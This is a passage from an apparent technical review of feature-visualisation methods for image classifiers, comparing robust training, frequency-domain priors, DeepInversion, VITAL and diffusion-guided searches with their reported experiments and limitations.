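For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for photographs. So these networks assign a class with high confidence to an enormous range of images that no person would put in that class.

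Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks of varying robustness. The more robust ones had lower $d$, but even the most robust accepted far more than people do, and the images began to agree with human perception only for the few classes with the lowest $d$. This seriously limits the 2019 findings. But part of the gap probably comes from Salvatore and colleagues' search method, which stops as soon as the network is confident. A robust network's gradient probably does little to remove the starting noise, so leftover noise could add to $d$ without contributing to the class score. Engstrom and colleagues ran a fixed 200 steps, which gives recognisable features more time to build up.

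A failed search is also weak evidence about the network's gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that try to reconstruct training images from a trained network, notes that an attack can fail even when it has meaningful gradients to follow, or can take a path where there are none. Unreadable images from an ordinary network could therefore be partly due to the search. But changing only the network makes such a large difference that its training must be a major part of the explanation.

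### Robustness away from natural images

Adversarial training only makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so it isn't obvious why the network's gradients should look like dogs or stripes. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation that treats natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. From any photograph, a few directions of change lead to other plausible photographs. If the photograph shows a dog, one of these directions might turn the dog's head. The remaining directions leave the surface and cover the same dog in speckle.

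Let $g$ be the gradient of a class output at a photograph, and split it into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Now add a little random noise $u$ of variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel value. The output changes by about $g\cdot u$, so its average squared change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If only the off-surface part of the noise remains, the figure is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

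$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

If the ratio on the left is small, the network is off-manifold robust, that is, it reacts much less to changes that leave the set of natural images than to changes overall. If the ratio on the right is small, the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface. For small noise the two properties are the same, and following the gradient of a network that has them will turn a photograph into something that still looks like a photograph. By contrast, if photographs of a class vary in about 20 directions out of 150,528, a gradient with no preferred direction would have only about 0.013% of its squared length along the surface.

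It is harder to explain why adversarial training would produce this property, since the attack can go in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training penalises all sensitivity, though only some of it is useful. A classifier has to react to changes along the surface to tell a dog from a cat, so the penalty on that sensitivity competes with accuracy. It never has to react to changes that leave the surface to classify the training photographs, so it can give up that sensitivity without becoming less accurate on them. They acknowledge that they don't prove this for deep networks, but it fits the linear case, where a penalty on the weights removes the leftover response to patterns that the training photographs lack.

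They also think that the relevant surface covers only the parts of an image that bear on its label. If the background gives no information about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, the best possible classifier ignores it, and its gradient there is zero. One test added an uninformative letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was far larger than for an ordinary network.

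For their main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, smoothing or a penalty on gradient size, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the surface. They measured alignment by comparing each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture to make it a more probable image of its class.

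All the training methods showed the same pattern. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to off-surface changes than to on-surface ones. Stronger training reduced off-surface sensitivity, left on-surface sensitivity roughly constant, and made the gradients more aligned. Beyond a certain strength, the networks also stopped responding to on-surface changes, accuracy fell steeply, and alignment worsened. The same decline occurred on a smaller version of ImageNet, so greater robustness does not always make gradients more readable.

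These measurements describe gradients at photographs, but activation maximisation from noise starts far from the surface, where the theory predicts little. The similarity measure also relies on another network, AlexNet, rather than human judges.

### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the other direction. They trained networks on unaltered photographs only, and added a penalty for each class whose gradient pointed away from a target direction:

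$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_{c}\big(1-\cos(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x))\big).$$

Some of the targets $g_c(x)$ were crude, such as the direction from the current photograph to one fixed example of class $c$, and others came from a diffusion model. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the diffusion targets, under attacks of size $\|\delta\|_2\le 0.5$.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
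|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned gradients | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 72.8% | 43.0% |

Even with a single example image as a crude target, the ResNet reached 46.6% accuracy under attack. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust, so meaningful gradients seem to lead to robustness as well as result from it.

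Aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness, however. Sandoval-Segura cites a 2020 study by Aggarwal and colleagues in which training against a weak attacker gave aligned gradients but little or no robustness. One way to reconcile this with Ganz and colleagues' work is that alignment concerns the gradient's direction, while robustness also depends on its length. Even if a network's gradient points towards cats, a small change to an image can still make the network label it "cat" if the gradient is very large.

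### Which network does the picture explain?

A readable image from a robust network explains that network, not the ordinary classifier in use, which has different weights and relies partly on different features. Suppose the ordinary classifier recognises cats partly by a texture too faint for people to see. A robust network trained on the same photographs may produce a clear picture of ears and whiskers, but the texture will be missing because robust training removed it. Someone who used the picture to explain the ordinary classifier would miss its reliance on the texture, which is what they most needed to know.

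Robust networks can also help produce images for other models, which makes it easy to lose track of which model an image is about. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains a classifier by altering a photograph until its label changes. It decides which alterations count as small using robust networks that are never the classifier being explained, so they act as a learned prior. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers a diffusion model with a robust classifier and gets better pictures than with an ordinary one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its classifier adversarially for this reason. Both papers aim only for better pictures, so it doesn't matter that the robust classifier differs from an ordinary one.

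The alternative is to use the robust network instead of the ordinary one, so that the picture explains the model in use. This usually lowers accuracy, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the loss of predictive but non-robust features among the explanations. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 labelled 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version.

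Later models do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 better. This may understate the loss, because some of the ordinary networks used training recipes that have since been improved. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% accuracy, against 91.0% for the best ordinary model of any kind.

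Readable images may not require much robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) trains what it calls a quasi-robust classifier to resist only very small changes to its input, and reports that the classifier stays highly accurate while its gradients are still good enough to synthesise images. That would mean giving up less accuracy to get readable images. But a slightly robust classifier may also keep more of the features that people can't see, and a readable image made from it could leave those features out.

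## How far do regularisation and image statistics go?

Robust training makes images readable by changing the network. To explain a network that is already in use, people have to keep its weights fixed and change the search instead. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and maximise $a(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between high activation and natural-looking images. Nobody has a formula for what photographs look like, so every hand-designed prior relies on a simpler property that most photographs share.

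### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a single row of pixels, one common version is

$$R(x) = \sum_i (x_{i+1}-x_i)^2.$$

In a row of 224 pixels, faint speckle that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a penalty of $223\times 0.2^2\approx 8.9$. A change from black to white has a penalty of 1 if it is a single sharp edge and about 0.004 if it is a smooth fade. The penalty therefore removes speckle first, but it also discourages edges, which it penalises over 200 times as much as fades.

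Another option is to blur the image slightly after every step. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel multiplies a component with $f$ cycles across a 224-pixel image by $\exp(-2\pi^2f^2/224^2)$. This is 0.9996 at 1 cycle and 0.02 at 100 cycles. If the gradient adds the same amount to both components at every step, the first can grow to about 2,500 times that amount, while the second never exceeds a fiftieth of it. Blurring is equivalent to a penalty that increases with frequency, as *Feature Visualization* explains, and it suppresses real edges as well as noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, is slightly better.

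With random transformations, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so in effect it maximises the average activation over many altered copies. This suppresses fine patterns. For example, shifting one-pixel-wide stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark, so if the original stripes raise a linear unit's activation by 5, the shifted ones lower it by 5, and the average effect is zero. Averaging reduces the activation from a picture of a dog's face much less, because most deep units that respond to the face still respond when it moves by a pixel.

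For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses this approach, applying random rotation, scaling and cropping to suppress high-frequency artefacts when visualising directions that stand for concepts such as "pool table" and "cat".

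### The Fourier parameterisation

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed the variables that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. Instead of changing pixels, the search changes a coefficient $z(f)$ for each wave, and the image's component at that frequency is

$$\hat x(f) = \frac{z(f)}{f}.$$

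Scaling the coefficients by $1/f$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, copies the way amplitude falls with frequency in photographs, so coefficients of equal size give an image with roughly natural proportions of coarse and fine detail.

Suppose the gradient with respect to the image has the same size $g$ at frequencies 1 and 100. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z(f)$ is $g/f$, so a step of plain gradient ascent changes the coefficient by $\epsilon g/f$. Converting back to the image divides by $f$ again:

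$$\Delta\hat x(f) = \frac{\epsilon g}{f^2}.$$

The image component moves by $\epsilon g$ at frequency 1 and by $\epsilon g/10{,}000$ at frequency 100, so the coarse component moves ten thousand times as far, although the network's gradient is the same size for both. In practice the ratio is probably nearer a hundred, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each coefficient so that all of them move at similar rates. This cancels one of the two factors of $1/f$. They also removed the correlation between colour channels in a similar way.

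Unlike blurring, changing the variables doesn't rule out any image. A fine pattern can still form if the gradient pushes towards it for long enough, and the highest possible activation is the same. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call this preconditioning, which changes the route of a search but not its goal. They found the images much better, and better still with random transformations, but couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different local maxima. The activation kept improving as they ran the search for exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search had not finished. On the other hand, preconditioning seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other constraint turned off.

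This weakness matters more in newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used the Fourier method to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Fel and colleagues didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, and they report that no number of random transformations fixes it in modern ones.

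### MACO: fixing the spectrum

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, makes the natural spectrum a strict requirement. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_x\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

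Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $r$ is the list of fixed magnitudes and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The only transformations are adding noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image on average. MACO optimises phase because experiments found that people's recognition of objects depended mainly on phase. More recently, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction.

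Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 500 class images for each of three networks. It did better than the Fourier method every time on two measures of similarity to photographs, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Fréchet Inception Distance for a ResNet was 312.7 with MACO and 318.2 with the Fourier method. The difference was larger when they tested the images on six other classifiers, which recognised 48% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier ones, depending on the pair of networks. They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more, and found that MACO images helped but Fourier images didn't.

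However, their ablation study suggests that the fixed spectrum has little effect on its own. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing the crops and noise raised the Fréchet distance of MACO images from 208.1 to 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of Fourier images made without transformations. The average class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7. So even with a natural spectrum, the search can still find unnatural images that produce strong activations, and excluding them depends heavily on the crops and noise.

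The constraint also prevents MACO from producing an image of evenly spaced stripes, even for a unit that responds to exactly that pattern, because such an image has most of its energy at a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, especially of a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum and would then score worse on their measures.

### Searching at many resolutions

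Direct Ascent Synthesis reaches a natural spectrum without fixing it. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from $1\times1$ to $224\times224$, all enlarged to full size:

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The search adjusts all the layers $P_r$ at once, and the $\tanh$ keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. As in the Fourier method, the choice of variables favours coarse structure. The single value in the $1\times1$ layer affects all 50,176 pixel positions, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions. This value changes the image 50,176 times as fast as the full-resolution layer does when those gradients are equal, and not at all when they are speckle that sums to zero.

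Fort and Whitaker visualised CLIP, a network trained to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. Their search raises the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", which amounts to maximising the activation along a direction in CLIP's last layer. Each of the 100 steps averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. The results are recognisable scenes, and they show that the power spectrum of one scene falls off as $1/f^2$, which corresponds to the $1/f$ amplitudes of photographs.

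Fort and Whitaker compare the components of their method, but only with three pictures. Optimising pixels directly gave adversarial-looking patterns. Adding random transformations and averaging over three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the layers then made the image readable. They report that neither the layers nor the transformations are enough alone, but that the method works with a single CLIP model. None of these models had adversarial training, so it isn't necessary for readable images if the search is right. Fort and Whitaker accept the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial patterns are also genuinely predictive, and describe their method as choosing the readable images among the many that match a phrase. The network may therefore also respond to patterns that the search avoided, even when the result is readable.

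The prompts also remove information. CLIP responds to written words, so the search tends to spell out the phrase in the image. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" from the objective, and for some images they added phrases such as "volumetric lighting" to improve the look. This makes sense for someone who wants attractive pictures, but the subtraction hides CLIP's response to writing. They report that quality varied between runs and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They ran no study with people and used only the final layer, so the method's value for inner neurons is still unknown.

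### DeepInversion: matching stored statistics

The constraints so far describe images. DeepInversion, from Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, instead constrains what happens inside the network. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and variance. During training, these layers keep a running average of both. The trained network therefore contains a rough record of how photographs activate each channel, and DeepInversion penalises images that don't fit it:

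$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat x)-\mu_l^{\text{stored}}\|_2 + \sum_l\|\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\sigma_l^{2,\text{stored}}\|_2.$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the channels in layer $l$, measured over a batch of synthetic images. The search also penalises total variation and large pixel values, and includes a term that rewards the chosen class.

To replace missing training data, Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They used these images to train a new ResNet-18 to imitate the original network, then tested it on real photographs. With no regularisation, the new network reached 13.6% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Penalties on the pixels raised this to 30.0%, and matching the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%. Adding a term that favours images on which the two networks disagree raised it to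 93.3%, compared with 95.4% for the original network. The original network classified the example images from every version correctly, so its classifications did not reveal these differences. The experiment shows that the images contain patterns useful for classifying real photographs, though people may not be able to read them.

The batch-normalisation statistics that DeepInversion uses are averages over the whole training set, so a batch of tiger images has to fit statistics that also reflect ambulances and teapots. This might explain some of the irrelevant backgrounds and odd colours that other researchers have noticed in the images. DeepInversion also can't be used directly on standard vision transformers, because they have no batch normalisation.

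### VITAL: matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the stored averages with statistics from selected real images. It also drops the activation from the objective, so it is strictly speaking an alternative to activation maximisation. It searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images.

The comparison uses a sort-matching loss. For each channel, the algorithm lists the activations at all positions for each reference image, sorts each list and averages the sorted lists. It then compares the synthetic image's largest value with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Suppose a channel has only four positions, with values 5, 0, 9 and 2 for the synthetic image, and the averaged reference list is 0, 1, 2, 6. The targets for the four positions are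 then 2, 0, 6 and 1, and the loss is the mean squared difference,

$$\tfrac14\big[(5-2)^2+(0-0)^2+(9-6)^2+(2-1)^2\big] = 4.75.$$

The gradient lowers the 5, the 9 and the 2. A synthetic image with dozens of dog's eyes would have high values at too many positions in the eye channels, so the loss discourages the repeated patterns common in other methods. But sorting discards position, so the loss does not directly require the eyes to be in the right place. Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of some pictures, such as one of a Persian cat, to the distribution matching. They also find that complex scenes, such as an ambulance, are hard for people to interpret.

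For a class output, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs with that class label as reference images. For an inner unit, it cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks the patches by how strongly they activate the unit on average, and keeps the top 50 from different photographs.

Inner units have the same problem as the bird and the branch. If a unit detects animal ears, its top patches may also contain grass, and plain matching would put grass in the picture. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes these scores by passing the unit's output back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. A grass channel may be highly active but contribute nothing to the ear unit, so its product is near zero and matching no longer favours adding grass.

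For class outputs, the main results leave out the relevance scores. When Görgün and colleagues included them for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the colour of its spore print, not the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between being easy to understand and being faithful to the network's reasoning. The class pictures they scored and showed to people are therefore the more readable version.

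### How VITAL compares with the other methods

Görgün and colleagues used four methods to make class images for an ImageNet ResNet50. They checked how many of the images the network assigned to the intended class, then did the same with CLIP, which they had not used to make the images.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | Among CLIP's top five guesses | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
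|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.30% | 6.73% | 18.27% | 422.4 |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 29.73% | 360.7 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 55.20% | 35.8 |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 92.56% | 58.8 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | 92.23% | – |

ResNet50's near-perfect recognition of VITAL images is less impressive than it looks, because its class scores are weighted sums of the average activation of each channel in the last block, and VITAL matches the distributions of those channels. If the match were perfect, every class score would equal its average over the reference photographs. Consistent with this, the VITAL image of a tiger received probabilities of 0.861 for "tiger" and 0.138 for "tiger cat", compared with 0.863 and 0.136 for ImageNet photographs. The Fréchet distance in this evaluation also uses ResNet50's own features, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that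 it is aligned with their objective.

CLIP's classifications are better evidence, and they show a large gap between VITAL and DeepInversion. VITAL also does much better than MACO on two vision transformers, where CLIP recognised 68.17% and 55.97% of VITAL images but only 3.93% and 17.53% of MACO images. On the first transformer, VITAL images even scored higher than real photographs (64.78%). CLIP's score measures how typical an image looks of its class, which isn't quite the same as whether a person can read it.

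MACO's poor result is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' tests, in which six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet. The two groups used different versions of ResNet50, image sizes and optimisers, which may explain some of the difference. MACO's use of crops may also matter. It scores crops during the search, so the full image may contain several partial objects that the network never had to recognise together. This would fit the even lower recognition rate of 2.10% that Görgün and colleagues found for MACO images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, although they thought these looked more readable. It would be unwise to rely on the exact size of MACO's disadvantage until an independent group repeats the comparison.

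For inner units, the supplement to *VITAL* compares synthetic images with the 50 real images that most activate each unit. Averaged over 90 units, a VITAL image produced a higher activation than a real image from this set about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. MACO and the Fourier method explicitly maximise activation, yet their images usually activated the unit less than these real images did. VITAL's figure is close to the 50% expected from copying the real images' statistics.

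### The 58-person study

Görgün and colleagues also tested readability with 58 volunteers, who filled in an online form. Of those who gave their details, 61.4% were men and 35.1% women, and 71.9% were aged 25 to 34. The study had three parts:

1. Participants saw a class name and pictures made by different methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected the word. There were ten classes.
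2. They saw real image patches that strongly activate an inner unit, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the VITAL and MACO pictures of that unit matched them. There were ten such sets.
3. They saw nine class pictures with no label or other hint, and described each in a word or short phrase. The form had three versions, so that each participant saw only one method's picture of a given class. A language model then scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the true class name.

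Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the third part, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's answers scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The third part is the best evidence that people can read VITAL's class pictures. In the first part, the label reveals the answer, as Görgün and colleagues point out. The design of the second part favours VITAL, because participants judged how closely the pictures resembled highly activating patches, and VITAL had used such patches as references. Nobody described pictures of inner units without help, although these units most need explaining because class outputs already have names. The study also didn't include real photographs for comparison. In a smaller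 follow-up, 42 people did a prediction task, and VITAL again did better than MACO.

### How much of the answer do the reference images supply?

An obvious objection to VITAL is that it needs 50 photographs of tigers to produce a picture of a tiger. The problem is most serious for class outputs. Without relevance scores, the class output plays no part in the search, because the label selects the photographs and the earlier layers supply the statistics. Swapping the final-layer weights for "tiger" and "ambulance" would then not change the picture VITAL returns for either label.

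The arms in Mordvintsev and colleagues' dumbbell images were evidence about the classifier because the search followed the dumbbell score. VITAL, however, would probably draw an arm whenever the reference photographs contain arms and the network's layers respond to them, whether or not the dumbbell output uses them. Relevance scores restore part of the causal link for inner units if the propagation method assigns relevance correctly.

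In VITAL's defence, the search uses only the network's channel activations for the photographs, not the photographs themselves, so a detail that doesn't affect those activations can appear in the picture only by chance. The picture therefore does contain information about the network, namely what its layers retain from the photographs.

Görgün and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the references. Photographs from outside the training set worked nearly as well, with CLIP recognising 61.63% of the resulting images. Using five photographs per class gave 57.60%, and going from 50 to 100 brought no improvement. But references chosen at random, without regard to class or activation, produced incoherent images.

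They also contaminated the references with photographs from other classes:

| Photographs from other classes | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.03% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.20% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.30% |

The VITAL paper presents this as evidence of stability, since even the most contaminated version did far better than older methods. It also supports the objection. The network was the same in every row and recognised the images equally well, but their readability changed with the reference photographs. At least some of what makes a VITAL image readable therefore comes from those photographs, and the network does not need it to recognise the class.

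Görgün and colleagues similarly object that, with learned generators, nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network. Zhou and colleagues think hand-designed constraints in general, including those in MACO and VITAL, may also introduce biases from outside the network. However, the bias differs between methods. MACO's fixed spectrum contains no information about tigers, so the shape of a tiger in a MACO image must come from the network, whereas in a VITAL image it could come from the choice of photographs.

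Real images can also reveal things that a single search would miss. When a unit responds to several unrelated things, VITAL can group its top patches by similarity and make a separate picture for each group. For one ResNet50 channel, this produced separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, which MACO had combined in one image. But someone could look at the grouped patches directly, and Görgün and colleagues didn't test whether people learn anything more from the synthetic pictures. Another useful test would be to keep the reference images fixed and change the network, for example by retraining it so that it no longer relies on some feature. If the picture stayed the same, it would reflect the photographs rather than the network.

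## What changes when a learned image generator guides the search?

Hand-designed priors each capture one or two properties of photographs, such as smoothness or the natural spectrum. A network trained to generate images like photographs captures many more, including which shapes, colours and backgrounds go together. Searching through such a network usually produces images that look like pictures of something, but part of what people see in them may come from the generator rather than the unit.

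### Searching over codes instead of pixels

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that two of them had already trained to invert part of CaffeNet, a classifier closely related to AlexNet. CaffeNet's first fully connected layer turns a photograph into a code of 4,096 numbers, and $G$ learned to redraw the photograph from this code. The training rewarded $G$ for matching the photograph's pixels and its activations in a classifier, and for fooling another network that was learning to tell generated images from photographs.

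After this training, the generator's weights stay fixed. To visualise a unit with activation $a$, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random code $y$.
2. Let the generator draw the image $G(y)$, and run the image through the network under study.
3. Use backpropagation to find how the activation changes with each entry of the code. The gradient passes back through the network, the image and the generator.
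4. Adjust the code to raise the activation, pull back any entry that exceeds the range typical of photographs, and repeat.

With a small penalty on large codes ($\lambda = 0.005$), the search solves

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\big(a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big).$$

With a learned generator, the search adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of the 154,587 pixel values in a 227 × 227 colour image, and it can return only images that the generator can produce.

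Codes from convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave more coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each entry of a convolutional code describes one small patch, so the search has to coordinate many patches without information about the whole picture, such as whether it should contain one robin or four. In contrast, an entry of a fully connected code can affect the whole image.

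Maximising CaffeNet's class outputs produced images with natural colours and sensible shapes, such as a table lamp with its shade and base. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that these outputs capture an object's overall structure, contrary to the suggestion in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. But the method often rendered dogs as patches of fur, and it produced poor pictures for hidden units that respond to faces.

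They judged image quality by eye and chose the penalty, learning rate and number of steps that gave the best images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

*Plug and Play Generative Networks*, a follow-up from largely the same group, addressed a lack of variety, since repeated searches for one class tended to end in similar images. It treats the task as drawing random samples, and updates the code by

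$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial\log p(y_t)}{\partial y_t} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial\log P_c(G(y_t))}{\partial y_t} + \text{noise}.$$

The first gradient moves the code towards codes that photographs typically produce. A network trained to repair corrupted codes estimates this gradient from the difference between a code and its repaired version. The second gradient raises the probability of class $c$, and the noise adds variety.

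### Steering a diffusion model

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, replaced the generator with Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text. Its $T$ denoising steps start from random noise $z_T$ in a compressed image space, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. An encoding of the text prompt influences every step. If the procedure adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise and the text encodings completely determine the picture, so backpropagation can carry a unit's gradient through all the steps. DiG-IN solves

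$$\max_{z_T,\,C_t,\,\varnothing_t}\; a\big(\mathcal{D}(z_0)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the noise-free result and $\mathcal{D}$ decodes it. $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$ are the encodings of the prompt and of an empty prompt, which the search can change separately at every step.

The search needs a good starting point. To visualise a neuron, Augustin and colleagues had a vision-language model list the objects in the training photographs that activate it most. They then generated pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion and started the search from the object whose pictures activated the neuron most on average. The result therefore depends partly on dataset examples, as it does in VITAL.

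In one example, four neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier all responded to some kind of water. The picture generated for each neuron showed a particular type of water and didn't strongly activate the other three neurons. This is good evidence that the pictures captured real differences between the neurons, because we wouldn't expect this pattern if the generator had simply drawn attractive water.

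Augustin and colleagues also started from real photographs and made two altered versions, one that raised a neuron's activation and one that lowered it, while penalising changes to the main object. For a neuron linked to "fiddler crab", the first version had more sand and the second had none. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, although the crab barely changed. The two versions share a starting photograph and a diffusion model, so the difference between them is better evidence about the neuron than either picture alone.

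The method can also search for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. A picture generated this way suggested the hypothesis that a CLIP classifier labels a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues confirmed it by finding real photographs of spoons on wooden tables on which CLIP made the same mistake.

### Searching over prompts

A narrower approach leaves the diffusion process alone and changes only the prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, optimised a few vectors that take the place of words:

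$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[a(G(z,t))\big],$$

where $t$ is the prompt and $z$ the starting noise. Each step of the search draws new noise, so the prompt has to work for many starting points. A user can also fix part of the prompt, for example to "a texture of", to find out which textures excite a class output.

In one study, 100 computer science students rated from 1 to 5 how much a synthetic image resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for an earlier method that optimises pixels. The classifier was a robust ResNet-50, so these ratings don't show how well the method works on an ordinary one.

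Pennisi and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which the right answer was known. They trained an age classifier on faces in which each age range came from a single ethnic group, and report that the images for each class clearly showed this planted bias. They also acknowledge that some searches get stuck and give unclear images, depending on the random start.

The optimised vectors usually don't correspond to real words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model, BERT, fills the blanks in a sentence, and the search adjusts an extra input to BERT so that the completed sentence makes Stable Diffusion draw images that activate the unit. A vision-language model then captions the images and writes a report on the classifier's apparent biases.

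Carnemolla and colleagues compared this with simpler prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. Human annotators had marked the classifier's most important features as spurious (not part of the object) for half of the classes and core (part of the object) for the other half. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that activated the intended class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
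|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| Captions of DiffExplainer images | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 |

For core features, prompting Stable Diffusion with the class name works almost as well as running the search. Stable Diffusion can already draw a marmot, so people learn little from a marmot picture that activates the "marmot" output about which parts of the marmot matter. The search seems more useful for spurious features, where it gains 20 points. This gain is uncertain because each group had only 15 classes and the standard deviations ranged from 15 to 45 points.

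### The tilted distribution

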